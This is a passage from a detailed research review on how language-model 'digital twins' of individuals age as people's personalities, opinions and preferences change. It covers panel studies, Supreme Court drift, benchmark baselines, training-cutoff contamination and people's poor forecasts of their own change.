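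The point about confounding is right, but the parallel movement is weaker evidence than Schimmack suggests, since steady ageing at the same rate throughout adulthood would produce it too. The newer study by Wright and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. Their model includes survey year and birth cohort, but it assumes that these cause only separate ups and downs, not long trends. If the whole population drifted steadily while the panels were running, the model's estimate of ageing could include that drift.

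Generations seem to differ in personality. Brandt, Drewelies and colleagues (2022), in *Acting Like a Baby Boomer?*, analysed 50 years of data on 4,732 people in the Seattle area, born between 1883 and 1976. At age 56, people born later were less agreeable, less neurotic, more extraverted and more open than people born earlier. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the researchers had to build each trait score from three to five true-or-false questions, with low internal consistency. Still, trying to age a twin by making it more like today's older people would partly give it another generation's personality.

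A twin's accuracy on a given day doesn't depend on why its principal changed. A principal who answers differently in 2013 no longer matches the 2005 record, whether the cause is ageing or the events of the period. The cause does matter to a builder who wants to correct the twin in advance, because a typical ageing curve might carry over to the next decade, while a period effect depends on events that haven't happened yet.

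The objection also applies only to averages. The yearly stabilities of 0.96 and 0.98 from Schimmack's own blog imply that a typical person changes by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations in ten years.

### Opinions and values

Lasting changes of opinion are hard to tell apart from temporary ones. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of how people answer survey questions. In the active updating model, people adjust their previous answer, and the adjusted answer becomes their new starting point. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency, and any departure from it is temporary.

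The two models differ in how they predict a person's third answer from the first two. One survey question asks whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work. Suppose someone strongly disagrees in 2008 (scored 1) and agrees in 2010 (scored 3). If people update, the best guess for 2012 is 3. If they have settled dispositions, the 2008 answer is as informative as the 2010 one, and the best guess is the average, 2.

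Kiley and Vaisey estimated which guess does better with the equation

E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The weight φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally useful, and it approaches 1 if only the more recent one matters. They applied this to 183 questions and scales from the General Social Survey, using panels that interviewed the same adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014.

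Most of the results fit settled dispositions better than lasting change. Much of the apparent change was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults. It was also more common in public behaviour, such as going to church or belonging to a party, than in private attitudes, such as political ideology. One reason may be that a congregation or party helps people stick to a change, while someone who privately changes an opinion lacks that support.

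For many private attitudes, a person's older answer is about as good a guide as their newer one. If someone gave one answer on such a question in 2022 and the opposite in 2024, the builder of a model of that person should take both into account instead of discarding the older one.

But the test can miss slow change. Measurement error pushes φ toward 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, and the effect can be large. In an invented example, a question has a reliability of 0.76, people's true positions on it have a stability of 0.95 over each two-year interval, and every real change lasts. With perfect measurement φ would be 1, but with this much error it would be about 0.58. Most people would read 0.58 as a sign of settled opinion, although stability over ten years would be only 0.77 (0.95 to the fifth power).

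The constant α also absorbs any shift that everyone makes together. If everyone in the country rates an idea one point higher than before, φ doesn't change, but every twin built before the shift will rate it one point too low. Kiley and Vaisey mention that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, and that three decades later the view was so rare that the question was dropped from the survey. They think changes like this come mainly from younger people replacing older people who die. If so, public opinion can change while most people keep their views, and a twin of one person may stay accurate throughout.

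Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that findings of stability come from short panels, and that longer ones show people's attitudes and values changing after major life transitions. Lersch used six long-running panels and a model that allows for both early influences and continued change. The objection is plausible because fast and slow change look similar over a few years.

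*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers should switch from asking whether people change to asking how much, which offers a way to reconcile the two camps. For 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, the study measured the share of the systematic variation in answers that comes from people changing over time. Change within people was common but generally small, and in the United States it was less common among college graduates. That is probably the best short answer for opinions as a whole, but a typical value across 609 questions is a poor guide to the one question on which a particular principal has changed their mind.

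Religion seems to be among the steadier values. In the panels that Wright and colleagues combined, the average importance of religion had the smallest total change of 32 characteristics, counting both increases and decreases. Again, this is an average, and some people will have lost their faith while others found one.

### Moral choices that flip within weeks

Some judgments vary so much from week to week that it is hard to say what would count as a change over years. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The participants saw the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks, in varying order. On the controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time on average. They were less consistent on cases they found difficult and took longer to decide.

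These people probably found the considerations on each side nearly balanced, so small things tipped their decisions. It's unlikely that many of them revised their moral views several times in two weeks. In the reliability formula, answers like these have low reliability, but we can't infer from this how stable they are. Someone might believe for decades that a patient's age should count a little, yet keep changing their verdict on a particular pair of patients.

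A record usually contains only one judgment per case, so a model trained on it will treat a choice that could have gone either way as firm, and may infer a principle from that choice. Retesting the person on the hard cases before training the model would show which answers were firm.

### Preferences around life events

The evidence that major life events change broad traits is mixed. According to Bleidorn and colleagues, people tend to become more extraverted and emotionally stable with their first romantic relationship, and more agreeable, conscientious and open when they leave school for college or work. Marriage and retirement have less consistent effects, and studies that compared new parents with similar people found little effect of having a child. The same event can also change different people in different ways. So even if a twin is updated with the news that its principal has married,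 it can't easily predict how the marriage affected the principal's personality.

Everyday preferences may react more. Li and colleagues ran a study with real people to set realistic rates of change for the simulated users in *HorizonBench*, and released the study with the benchmark. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, from spicy food and crowded places to taking risks and helping others at a personal cost, and predicted their own later ratings. They also named something new that they intended to do within the coming fortnight, and gave ratings for six preferences that it might change. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

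Of the planned events, 470 had taken place or were under way by the next survey and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of these, between two and five of the six related preferences had moved by at least three points, which is the distance from the neutral midpoint to strong liking. Those preferences had moved by 3.6 points on average. If one planned experience in six really changes people's preferences this much within two weeks, a twin's information about everyday preferences could be out of date within months.

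The figure is very sensitive to the choice of threshold.

| Minimum movement | Events after which two to five of six preferences moved that far |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

More importantly, Li and colleagues did not subtract ordinary rating noise. The method in their appendix takes the absolute difference between the two ratings and counts how many of these differences reach the threshold. The high threshold excludes small random changes but not large ones. Suppose each rating had a 13% chance, independent of the others, of moving by three points or more for reasons unrelated to the event. Two or more of the six would then do so about 18% of the time, which would account for the whole reported effect. Answers that varied this much would be fairly noisy, but that is possible for single ratings of this kind.

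Researchers could probably check this with the same dataset. Participants also rated six preferences for planned events that they then delayed or cancelled. Li and colleagues left these events out of the calculation, but they would make a natural comparison group. If 15% of the cancelled events also came before large shifts, hardly any of the 17.5% would be due to the events. If only 3% did, most of it would be. Until someone makes that comparison, 17.5% should be treated as the rate of large shifts after an event, which may include shifts the event didn't cause.

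The sample is also unusual. All but one of the participants with a recorded age band were under 40, and 87% of all 160 participants worked in data annotation or AI training. Younger adults seem to change more, so a sample of retired people might have given a lower figure. The events may not have been turning points, because the survey asked only for a new experience in the coming fortnight. That period is also too short to show whether the new preferences lasted.

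### Which judgments age slowly and which quickly

Broad traits, such as how cautious or sociable someone is, probably change most slowly. They look more stable partly because a trait score combines answers to several questions, so measurement errors partly cancel out. *Personality Stability and Change* also reports that narrower traits are less stable than broad ones. Personality research therefore offers builders only limited reassurance, since principals want their twins to answer particular questions, not to reproduce a trait score.

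Political and social attitudes also seem to change slowly, at least after early adulthood, but a single answer is a noisy measure of them. By contrast, people report public commitments, such as party membership, consistently, and when these do change, the change tends to last. A twin may therefore be right about its principal's party for fifteen years, then suddenly become wrong and stay wrong. For this kind of judgment, the average rate of change is a poor guide, and it is more useful to know whether the principal has switched.

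Preferences about daily life, such as food, routines or how to spend a weekend, are the most likely to change within months, especially among young people and after a change in circumstances. But the evidence for this is the weakest, because it comes largely from the uncorrected figures in the 13-week study.

The manager who rejected applicants without degrees would have judgments of several of these kinds. A twin might stay accurate about the manager's general level of caution for ten years. It could also be accurate about the degree rule for years, then become permanently wrong if a few months of working with certain colleagues changed the manager's mind. The twin's answer on a borderline applicant might differ from the manager's next week, even though the manager hadn't changed.

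## Predicting a person's later answers from an earlier record

To test whether a twin still matches its principal as time passes, a researcher has to pick a date, build the twin only from what the principal said before it, and score the twin on what the principal said afterwards. Few researchers have done this. Kinzinger and Hartmann, for example, built and scored their twins within a single year's wave of a German panel, although the panel has run for 41 years. Studies that split the record by date differ in what data the twin gets and what it is compared with, and both choices affect what the results mean.

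### What a twin has to beat

Suppose 100 managers are asked in 2021 whether job applicants need a degree, and 60 say yes. By 2026, nine of those 60 have changed their minds, and so have six of the other 40, which leaves 57 in favour. Models that perfectly reproduce each manager's 2021 answer will match 85 managers in 2026, while predicting the most common answer for everyone would match only 57. The models score 28 percentage points higher even though they miss all 15 changes of mind.

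The repeat-last-answer baseline exposes this. It is the accuracy reached by assuming that each person will answer exactly as last time, which here is 85%, the same as the twins' score. To do better, a twin has to predict some real changes without inventing too many others. Suppose a share c of people change their answer to a yes-or-no question. The twins catch a share h of those changes, and wrongly predict a change for a share f of the people who stayed put. Then

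accuracy = (1 − c)(1 − f) + ch

which is higher than the baseline of 1 − c only if ch is greater than (1 − c)f. With c at 0.15, twins that catch half of the changes can invent one for fewer than 9% of the people who stayed put. Most people keep most of their answers, so a model will often score best by predicting no change at all.

A model can also beat the baseline of repeating a person's last answer without predicting any change in their view. The last answer may have been a slip, and a model that inferred the person's usual answer from the rest of the record would then be more accurate even if their view had never changed. The most informative test therefore scores people whose views changed separately from those whose views didn't, and uses several earlier answers to establish each person's earlier view.

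### Dutch answers from 2023

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys a representative sample of Dutch households. They built digital personas from answers respondents gave before 2023 and scored them against the same respondents' later answers, with 500 respondents for each of two tasks.

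The panel repeats core questionnaires on subjects such as health, politics and religion, and also runs one-off surveys on particular topics. In the main task, the twins had to predict a person's 2023 core answers from that person's answers to the one-off surveys. The researchers tried four designs with three models. The simplest twin was given 34 background facts, such as age, income and household. Another was also given a summary of up to 1,500 words of the person's past answers. The last two added the past answers most relevant to the question, which software chose by shared words or by similar meaning.

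| What the twin received | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | – | – |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 48.6% | 51.5% |
| Background and summary | 52.1% | 49.7% | 52.8% |
| The same, with answers chosen by shared words | 52.9% | 51.0% | 53.6% |
| The same, with answers chosen by meaning | 53.1% | 51.0% | 53.4% |

The best twin matched about 54% of answers exactly, compared with 48% for a model that knew nothing about the person. For all three models, adding the survey history to the background facts raised the share of exact matches by only two to two and a half percentage points.

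This is a poor result, but it doesn't show how much the age of the record affects accuracy. The twins had no earlier answers to the questions they had to predict, so a wrong prediction could mean that the person had changed, or that a one-off survey on another subject contained little information about their religious beliefs. Researchers could separate these explanations by also scoring the same twins on core answers from 2022, since the questions would be just as unfamiliar and only the time gap would differ.

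The study also lacks the most useful comparison, which is repeating each person's last answer. Jia and colleagues left out the most common answer as a baseline because calculating it requires the answers the twins are supposed to predict. Earlier answers don't have this problem, because the core questionnaires recur and many respondents' previous answers to the same questions were already on file. If people repeated 65% of their core answers from one year to the next (an invented figure), copying the old answers would have beaten every twin in the table by more than 11 points.

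The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and for respondents who gave common answers. Predicting a person's answers in these cases requires the least information about that person.

### American answers from 2019

A second study, *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026), used Americans' Changing Lives, a survey in which the same adults answered questions in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019. Models predicted a person's answer in 2019 from the earlier waves, including that person's previous answers to the same question. The best of 35 models was right 65% of the time.

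Whether 65% accuracy is good depends on how many respondents gave the same answer in 2019 as in 2011. If 70% did, copying each person's 2011 answer would have been more accurate than using the best model. If only 55% did, the rest of the record made the model more accurate than copying.

Ziems and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether larger models would do better. They measured how error falls with training compute in 85 small models, and then how error relates to accuracy in 35 larger ones. Together, these results suggest that gaining another five points on this task would take over 1,000 times more compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. Other kinds of simulation seemed to improve much more with compute. In one learning experiment, about 40 times more would be enough to raise accuracy from 72% to 90%. However, about a third of the behavioural tasks were not expected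 to improve with scale either. These projections are also long extrapolations, which the researchers offer as rough magnitudes.

The limit may come partly from language models' weakness with sequences in time, which Ziems and colleagues mention, and partly from people's own inconsistency. The Stanford participants repeated only 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks. The questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but a ceiling of 77% after eight years would not be far below what people's own consistency allows. In that case, a larger model wouldn't help, because the record doesn't contain the missing information.

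All 35 were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or reason. The best of them, Yi 1.5 34B, is from 2024. Ziems and colleagues say their results may not hold for frontier reasoning models, so the 65% is best treated as a lower bound on what current systems could do.

### The right amount of change in the wrong people

A simulation can change its answers about as much as real people do without matching any individual's changes. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 members of the British panel Understanding Society across 15 waves. After each wave, they gave each agent the new life events of the person it simulated, then asked it opinion questions from that wave. They compared the pattern of changes in the agents' answers from one wave to the next with the pattern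 among the real respondents, using a measure where zero is a perfect match.

With Llama 3.1 8B, agents that had only a fixed profile scored 0.389, agents with the full history in the prompt scored 0.363, and agents trained on their own events scored 0.333. The order was the same for the other two models, although for one of them the gain over the fixed profile was too small to be statistically reliable. Life histories therefore seem to make simulated change somewhat more realistic. But the measure compares groups, not individuals, so the score would be perfect if ten people moved from "agree" to "disagree" and ten other people's agents made the same move. The agents also knew what had happened to their principals up to the wave in question, so the test measured how well they responded to known events, not how well they forecast.

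Simulated people can also change their answers too often. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) used a survey in which Americans answered 14 political questions and most answered them again ten days later. The real respondents switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Simulated respondents based on a Qwen model switched in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases, depending on the method, even though they had no new experiences between the two rounds. The methods make simulated people more varied, for instance by adding invented backstories or drawing answers more randomly, but they also make each simulated person less consistent.

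Bang and colleagues instead gave every simulated person some fixed departures from their party's line and made the model favour its most likely answers more strongly. The switching rate fell to 7.4%, close to the human rate. Matching the human rate is useful for simulating a public, but it can make individual twins less accurate. If eight people in 100 switch sides on a yes-or-no question and the twins of eight other people switch, 16 twins are wrong, compared with eight if every twin had repeated the old answer.

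(The Stanford twins had the opposite fault, since they agreed with themselves more often than their principals did. Whether a twin appears fickle or rigid depends largely on how the builder draws its answers, and says little about the principal.)

Two further studies compared how people and models changed their answers. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), people and models stated a belief, saw others' views and answered again. The models changed their answers more than the people did, and the sizes of their changes correlated only weakly with those of the individuals they represented. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used the records of a real citizens' panel on whether to resume building a plant. After the panel members read the background information, their support rose from 57.0% to 59.3%. In two versions of the simulation, support also moved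 closer to 59.3%, but by falling. A comparison of only the final figures would have missed that the agents and the panel moved in opposite directions.

### How fast accuracy should fall

The stability figures for people allow a rough forecast of how a twin will age. Let T be the twin's prediction, X₀ the principal's position when the record ends and X₁ the position some years later, all rescaled to have the same average and spread across people. The later position can be split into a part that follows from the earlier one and a part that is new:

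X₁ = sX₀ + u

where s is stability and u is the new part. If the twin knows nothing about the change, T is unrelated to u, and therefore

correlation of T with X₁ = s × correlation of T with X₀

Suppose the twins' predictions correlate 0.64 with people's scores at the start, and the scores' stability over ten years is 0.72, as in the invented questionnaire example earlier. The predictions should then correlate 0.64 × 0.72, or about 0.46, with people's scores ten years later.

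The stability figure in this formula has to be corrected for measurement error. Using the uncorrected ten-year correlation from that example, 0.55, would give 0.35. That is too low, because noise in people's answers has already reduced the 0.64 and would be counted twice. The 0.64 should also come from answers given on a different day from the record, to exclude the same-sitting effect seen in the Stanford study.

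With the two yearly stabilities that Schimmack discusses, a starting correlation of 0.64 would fall as follows.

| Years after the record ends | Stability of 0.96 a year | Stability of 0.98 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

So the decline is slow for broad traits. For most twins today, the initial errors are probably larger than those a few years would add.

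The same calculation shows that a twin is mainly useful for questions the principal has never been asked. In the questionnaire example, a person's old score correlates 0.76 with their score two weeks later and 0.55 with their score ten years later. The twin's predictions correlate 0.64 and 0.46 with those same later scores. Both correlations shrink by the same factor, so the old score remains the better predictor however long the interval. If the principal has already answered a question, their old answer is the better guide unless the twin starts out more accurate than a retest.

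A similar formula applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as those of the manager whose view had flipped on about 21% of files after two years. If a twin matched the manager's view on 80% of files at the start, and its mistakes are unrelated to the flips, it should now match on 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.21, or about 67%. The second term counts the files where the twin was wrong about the old view and is right about the new one by chance.

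These estimates assume that the twin's prediction is unrelated to the change in the person's views. If the two are related, accuracy could be higher or lower than estimated. For example, the manager's record might be full of remarks about judging people by their work, which fit poorly with the degree rule. A twin that gives too little weight to the rule would be wrong in 2024 but right in 2026, after the manager has dropped it. If the prediction had a correlation of just 0.1 with the new part of people's positions, the ten-year figure would rise from 0.46 to 0.53. But if the twin exaggerates its principal's views and the principal later becomes more moderate, accuracy will fall faster than the formula predicts. The formula also misses any shift shared by the whole population, because such a shift leaves correlations unchanged.

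A model might also learn what usually happens next in lives like the principal's. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in the German panel. It predicted which event would come next, and when, three times as well as the best alternative. A twin with that ability might predict that its principal will soon change jobs or retire, but it would still have to predict how the event will affect this person's opinions, which is harder.

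### Supreme Court justices

Most of this evidence comes from survey answers that had no consequences for the respondent. Justices of the US Supreme Court make consequential decisions for decades and publish dated reasons for many of them, so their records offer a rare chance to test predictions of professional judgment.

Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, examined votes from 1937 to 2005 and found that nearly every justice had moved left or right, and some had changed direction several times. Presidents could rely on their appointees to vote as expected in their first terms on the Court, but most justices had begun to shift before they had served ten years.

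These shifts affected the law. In 2003, Sandra Day O'Connor gave the fifth vote to uphold the University of Michigan law school's affirmative action programme. Epstein and colleagues estimate that she probably would not have done so if her early preferences had not changed. A twin built from her early opinions would probably have mispredicted her vote in a case where lawyers had good reason to consult it.

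Harry Blackmun dissented in 1972 when the Court struck down the existing death penalty statutes, and in 1994 he declared that he would no longer take part in upholding executions. He told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before and that the Court had moved. His remark points to a difficulty in measuring drift, because researchers infer a justice's position from votes, and the cases change from year to year. A different mix of cases can make a justice seem to have changed. Farnsworth (2007) discusses the limits of the standard scores for this purpose in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*. Drift is hard to dispute in a case like Blackmun's, but the size of any one justice's shift is less certain.

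It is also unclear how soon a record becomes representative. *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences about Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Quinn and colleagues, 2008) describes conflicting earlier findings. One scholar found that most justices vote unusually in their first year, others thought the pattern too rare to be general, and a third group found it in about half of the justices. A model trained on the record of someone new to a job may have a similar problem, because the record comes from when the person was still learning the job.

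Attempts to predict individual Supreme Court justices' votes have used very different information. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a statistical model by Guimera and Sales-Pardo that predicted 83% of individual votes, but it relied on the other eight justices' votes in the same case, which nobody has before a ruling. In *Blind Judgement* (2023), Hamilton came closer to building a stand-in for each justice by training nine models, each on one justice's opinions. Together, the models predicted the Court's rulings in 96 cases better than chance.

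*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt. A model read a justice's earlier opinions and rated them on 14 questions, such as whether the justice follows the text of a law or its purpose. The averaged ratings formed the justice's profile. The model then received this profile, the facts of a later case and the legal question, but not the justice's name, and predicted the justice's answer. The researchers tested each of 110 cases twice, once for the justice who wrote the majority opinion and once for the justice who wrote the dissent. A model that ignored the profile would give the same answer for both justices and score 50%. The ten models averaged 61.7%, and the best reached 71.2%.

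They also tried several ways of combining old and new opinions. A plain average beat 50% by 11.7 points. Giving older opinions steadily less weight raised the margin to 11.9 points, while using only the latest relevant opinion on each question gave 8.8. When the researchers added opinions that a justice had joined but not written, giving older ones less weight gained 0.6 points over the plain average. The old opinions therefore still helped with prediction, and discarding them reduced accuracy more than weighting them equally with new ones. That fits the survey evidence that one recent answer is a noisy guide. It doesn't show that drift is harmless, since these profiles included opinions right up to the case being predicted. Measuring how much drift reduces accuracy would require ending the record five or ten years earlier and running the same test.

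Forecasts of the Court as a whole need a baseline too. According to Feldman (2026), the side that brings the appeal has won at least 66% of the time, so a forecaster who always picks that side will be right about two-thirds of the time. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four language models forecast every case argued in the term that began in October 2025, and concluded that the usual measures made the models look better than they were.

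### The underlying model's own cutoff date

Two dates matter when testing a twin, the end of the principal's record and the underlying model's training cutoff, which is the latest date its training data cover. A test that uses only answers given after the record ends can still be unfair because of the training cutoff.

When Zheng and colleagues gave the models a case without any profile, the models chose the Court's actual ruling 90.9% of the time, mostly because they had memorized it. Hiding the justice's name didn't prevent this, since the facts were enough to identify the case. The two-sided design matters because if the researchers had scored only majority opinions, models with no information about any justice would have looked like very accurate twins.

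Private individuals' survey answers are much less likely to be in the training data, and access to the LISS data is restricted. But models released in 2025 or 2026 were presumably trained on news and opinion polls from 2023, so they may contain information about how Dutch opinion changed after the twins' records ended. That information, which wouldn't exist yet in a real forecast, could help a twin predict a change that its principal shared with everyone else.

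The surest remedy is to score the twin on answers the person gave after the model's training cutoff. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) does this with the 2021 wave of an American household panel and openly available models whose cutoffs are documented. Stillwell and Harrington's models could not have read the rulings if their training ended before the term began. If a later test isn't possible, researchers can disguise the event. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, all six models knew what the real panel had recommended, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a fictional name for the plant.

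A later training cutoff usually helps a twin that is in use. If the manager's record ends in 2024 and the model's training data ends in 2026, the twin can take account of an employment law passed in between, though the record doesn't show what the manager thinks of it. But replacing the underlying model can also change the twin's answers when neither the manager nor the record has changed, particularly on questions that the record barely covers, where the answers depend more on the model's own tendencies. A firm that switches models should therefore rerun the old test questions before it treats a new answer as a sign that the manager's views have changed.

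## How well people predict their own future preferences

If a model can't forecast how its principal will change, the principal could try to do so instead. In 2024 the manager could have told the twin to expect them to become less strict about degrees within a few years, or could have certified that the twin would still represent their judgment in 2028. Both ideas depend on people foreseeing their own changes, which psychologists have tested for traits, values, tastes and life satisfaction. The results are mostly discouraging, although the best-known finding is less secure than it looks.

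### The end-of-history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all recruited through the website of a French television programme. In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire about their current selves. They then filled it in again, some randomly assigned to answer as they would have ten years earlier and the rest as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers measured how much each person's two sets of answers differed, ignoring direction.

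Quoidbach and colleagues compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that both described the same decade of life. The 28-year-olds, for example, remembered more change since 18 than the 18-year-olds expected by 28. The gap appeared across the whole age range, and also for basic values, such as security and success, and for favourites, such as a type of music or a best friend. They called it the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to think they have just become the person they will remain.

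A smaller study asked 170 people about concert spending. Some named their favourite band and gave the most they would pay now to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years ago and gave the most they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average and the second $80, which the researchers took as evidence that people overpay for future chances to indulge present tastes. Jarrett (2013), in *“The End of History Illusion” Illusion*, doubts that the comparison is fair. Fans of an old favourite may have disliked its later albums or already seen it several times, and people cannot yet know whether the same will happen with a current favourite.

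### Faulty memory or honest uncertainty

The main studies compare predicted change with remembered change, so the gap between the two could arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. They used a kind of correlation that falls as two sets of scores move apart. It was 0.52 between the two MIDUS measurements, 0.51 between current and remembered personality in their own sample, and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember roughly how much they had changed but underestimate how much they would change.

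That check is weaker than it looks, because the MIDUS figure includes random error from two occasions, while people gave their current and predicted answers in one sitting. If the MIDUS questionnaire had a reliability of 0.76, as in the earlier example, the figure for people's true positions would be about 0.68 (0.52 / 0.76). On that assumption, people predicted roughly the right amount of change but remembered more change than had occurred.

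Jarrett also relays a statistical objection. Suppose a manager now rates the importance of a degree at 6, and thinks that in ten years the rating is equally likely to be 4 or 8. The best single forecast is 6, so the study would record a predicted change of zero, even though the rating will move by two points either way. If c is the current rating and p the future one, the study in effect compares |c − E(p)|, the distance to the expected rating, with the average of |c − p|. That average is never smaller than the distance to the expected rating, so a perfectly calibrated person can appear to have the illusion.

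Favourites raise the same problem. If each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing in a decade, the best guess for each is "the same", though on average two will change. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to same or different for the main analysis. On the full scale, the effect was still statistically significant, but its standardised size fell from 0.19 to 0.06.

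One follow-up avoids the problem of direction. In it, 1,163 people reported how much they had changed as a person over the last ten years and how much they expected to change over the next ten. They still expected less change than they remembered. The tendency is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The tendency to expect less change in the future than in the past also seems to vary between people and traits. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes a comparison by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura that found Americans more prone to it than Japanese people. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022) found it for openness and sociability, which participants thought had risen in the past but would stay the same in the future. They found a different pattern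 for other traits. A builder therefore can't correct every principal's forecast by the same amount.

### Forecasts checked against later answers

A better test is to record people's predictions and later compare them with what happened. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Participants rated their personality and values and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and recalled their original ratings. On average, they underestimated how much they would change. They also underestimated how much they had changed, though by somewhat less, which counts against the idea that people exaggerate past change.

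Random error may still explain part of the result, since it inflates the measured change. Only the ten-item personality questionnaire, which the 2013 study also used, didn't show the pattern. People's answers to it correlated 0.92 over two weeks, compared with 0.80 for the five-item version, which did show the pattern. If the underestimation shrinks with more reliable measures, some of it was probably noise, but one questionnaire over four months isn't enough evidence to be sure.

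Errors about the direction of change are harder to dismiss. In the year-long study, students predicted that their traits would improve by an average of nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale, but the actual average hardly changed. About half declined, by 12 points on average, after predicting a rise of nearly 4. Molouki and colleagues suggest that hopes influence such predictions. A manager who tells a twin "I'll become more open-minded" may be describing an ambition, and if the manager doesn't change, a twin that acts on the statement will misrepresent them.

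The distinction between amount and direction also matters in a dispute over life satisfaction. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used data from 2,390 MIDUS participants who rated their lives from 0 to 10, predicted their rating ten years ahead, and gave a new rating about nine years later. Average satisfaction stayed flat, but younger and middle-aged adults had expected too much improvement and older adults too much decline. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people either forecast accurately or expected too much change. *Realism and Illusion in Americans' Temporal Views of Their Life Satisfaction* (Lachman, Röcke and colleagues, 2008) had found a similar pattern of expectations among young and older adults, with the older adults more accurate.

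Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* that average ratings can stay flat even when individuals' ratings change a lot, and that people underestimated how much their own would change. Busseri and Harris (2020) then repeated that analysis on their sample in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* and got the same result. Ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.97 points, compared with the 0.82 people had predicted. Of the participants, 36% had expected too little change, 26% too much and 38% the right amount.

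Both sides are right about the numbers, but the gap of 0.15 points is small. It would appear if 15 people in 100 gave a rating one point further from their old one for no lasting reason. The figures on direction matter more for a twin. Only 32% of people correctly predicted their later rating, while 38% predicted the right amount of movement, so about 6% predicted the right amount in the wrong direction.

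### Projection bias

Economists have a more exact account of how forecasts go wrong. Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Their model is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume or experience, s is the state they will be in at the time, such as hungry or used to a new job, and s′ is the state they are in now. The function u gives the value of c to someone in a given state, and ũ is the value the person predicts. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the bias. The forecast is correct when α is 0, and when α is 1 the person assumes their tastes will not change.

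Suppose the manager in 2024 rates the value of hiring someone without a degree at 2 out of 10, and would rate it at 8 after a year of working with colleagues who never went to university. If α is 0.4, the manager who imagines that year predicts a rating of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2, or 5.6. If the manager hires only at 6 or above, they will tell the twin that they would still reject the applicant, even though they correctly predicted that their view would soften.

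Loewenstein and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen had office workers choose a snack to receive a week later. The researchers approached some workers just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and set each delivery for one of those two times of day. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

| State when choosing | Delivery when hungry | Delivery when full |
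|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Workers adjusted for how hungry they expected to be, but not by enough. If the 78% and the 26% reflect what people really want in each state, hungry workers choosing for an afternoon when they would be full erred toward their present taste by 16 of the 52 points between those figures, or 31%. Full workers choosing for an afternoon when they would be hungry erred by 22 points, or 42%. These are only rough values of α, because the model describes how an individual values something and these percentages are shares of a group, but they are large for something as familiar as hunger.

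If α were known, a builder could correct the bias by dividing the principal's predicted change by 1 − α. With α at 0.4, the manager's predicted rise of 3.6 points would become 3.6 / 0.6, or the correct 6 points. But this works only when the principal has the direction right. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a likely exception, since people expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated by it.

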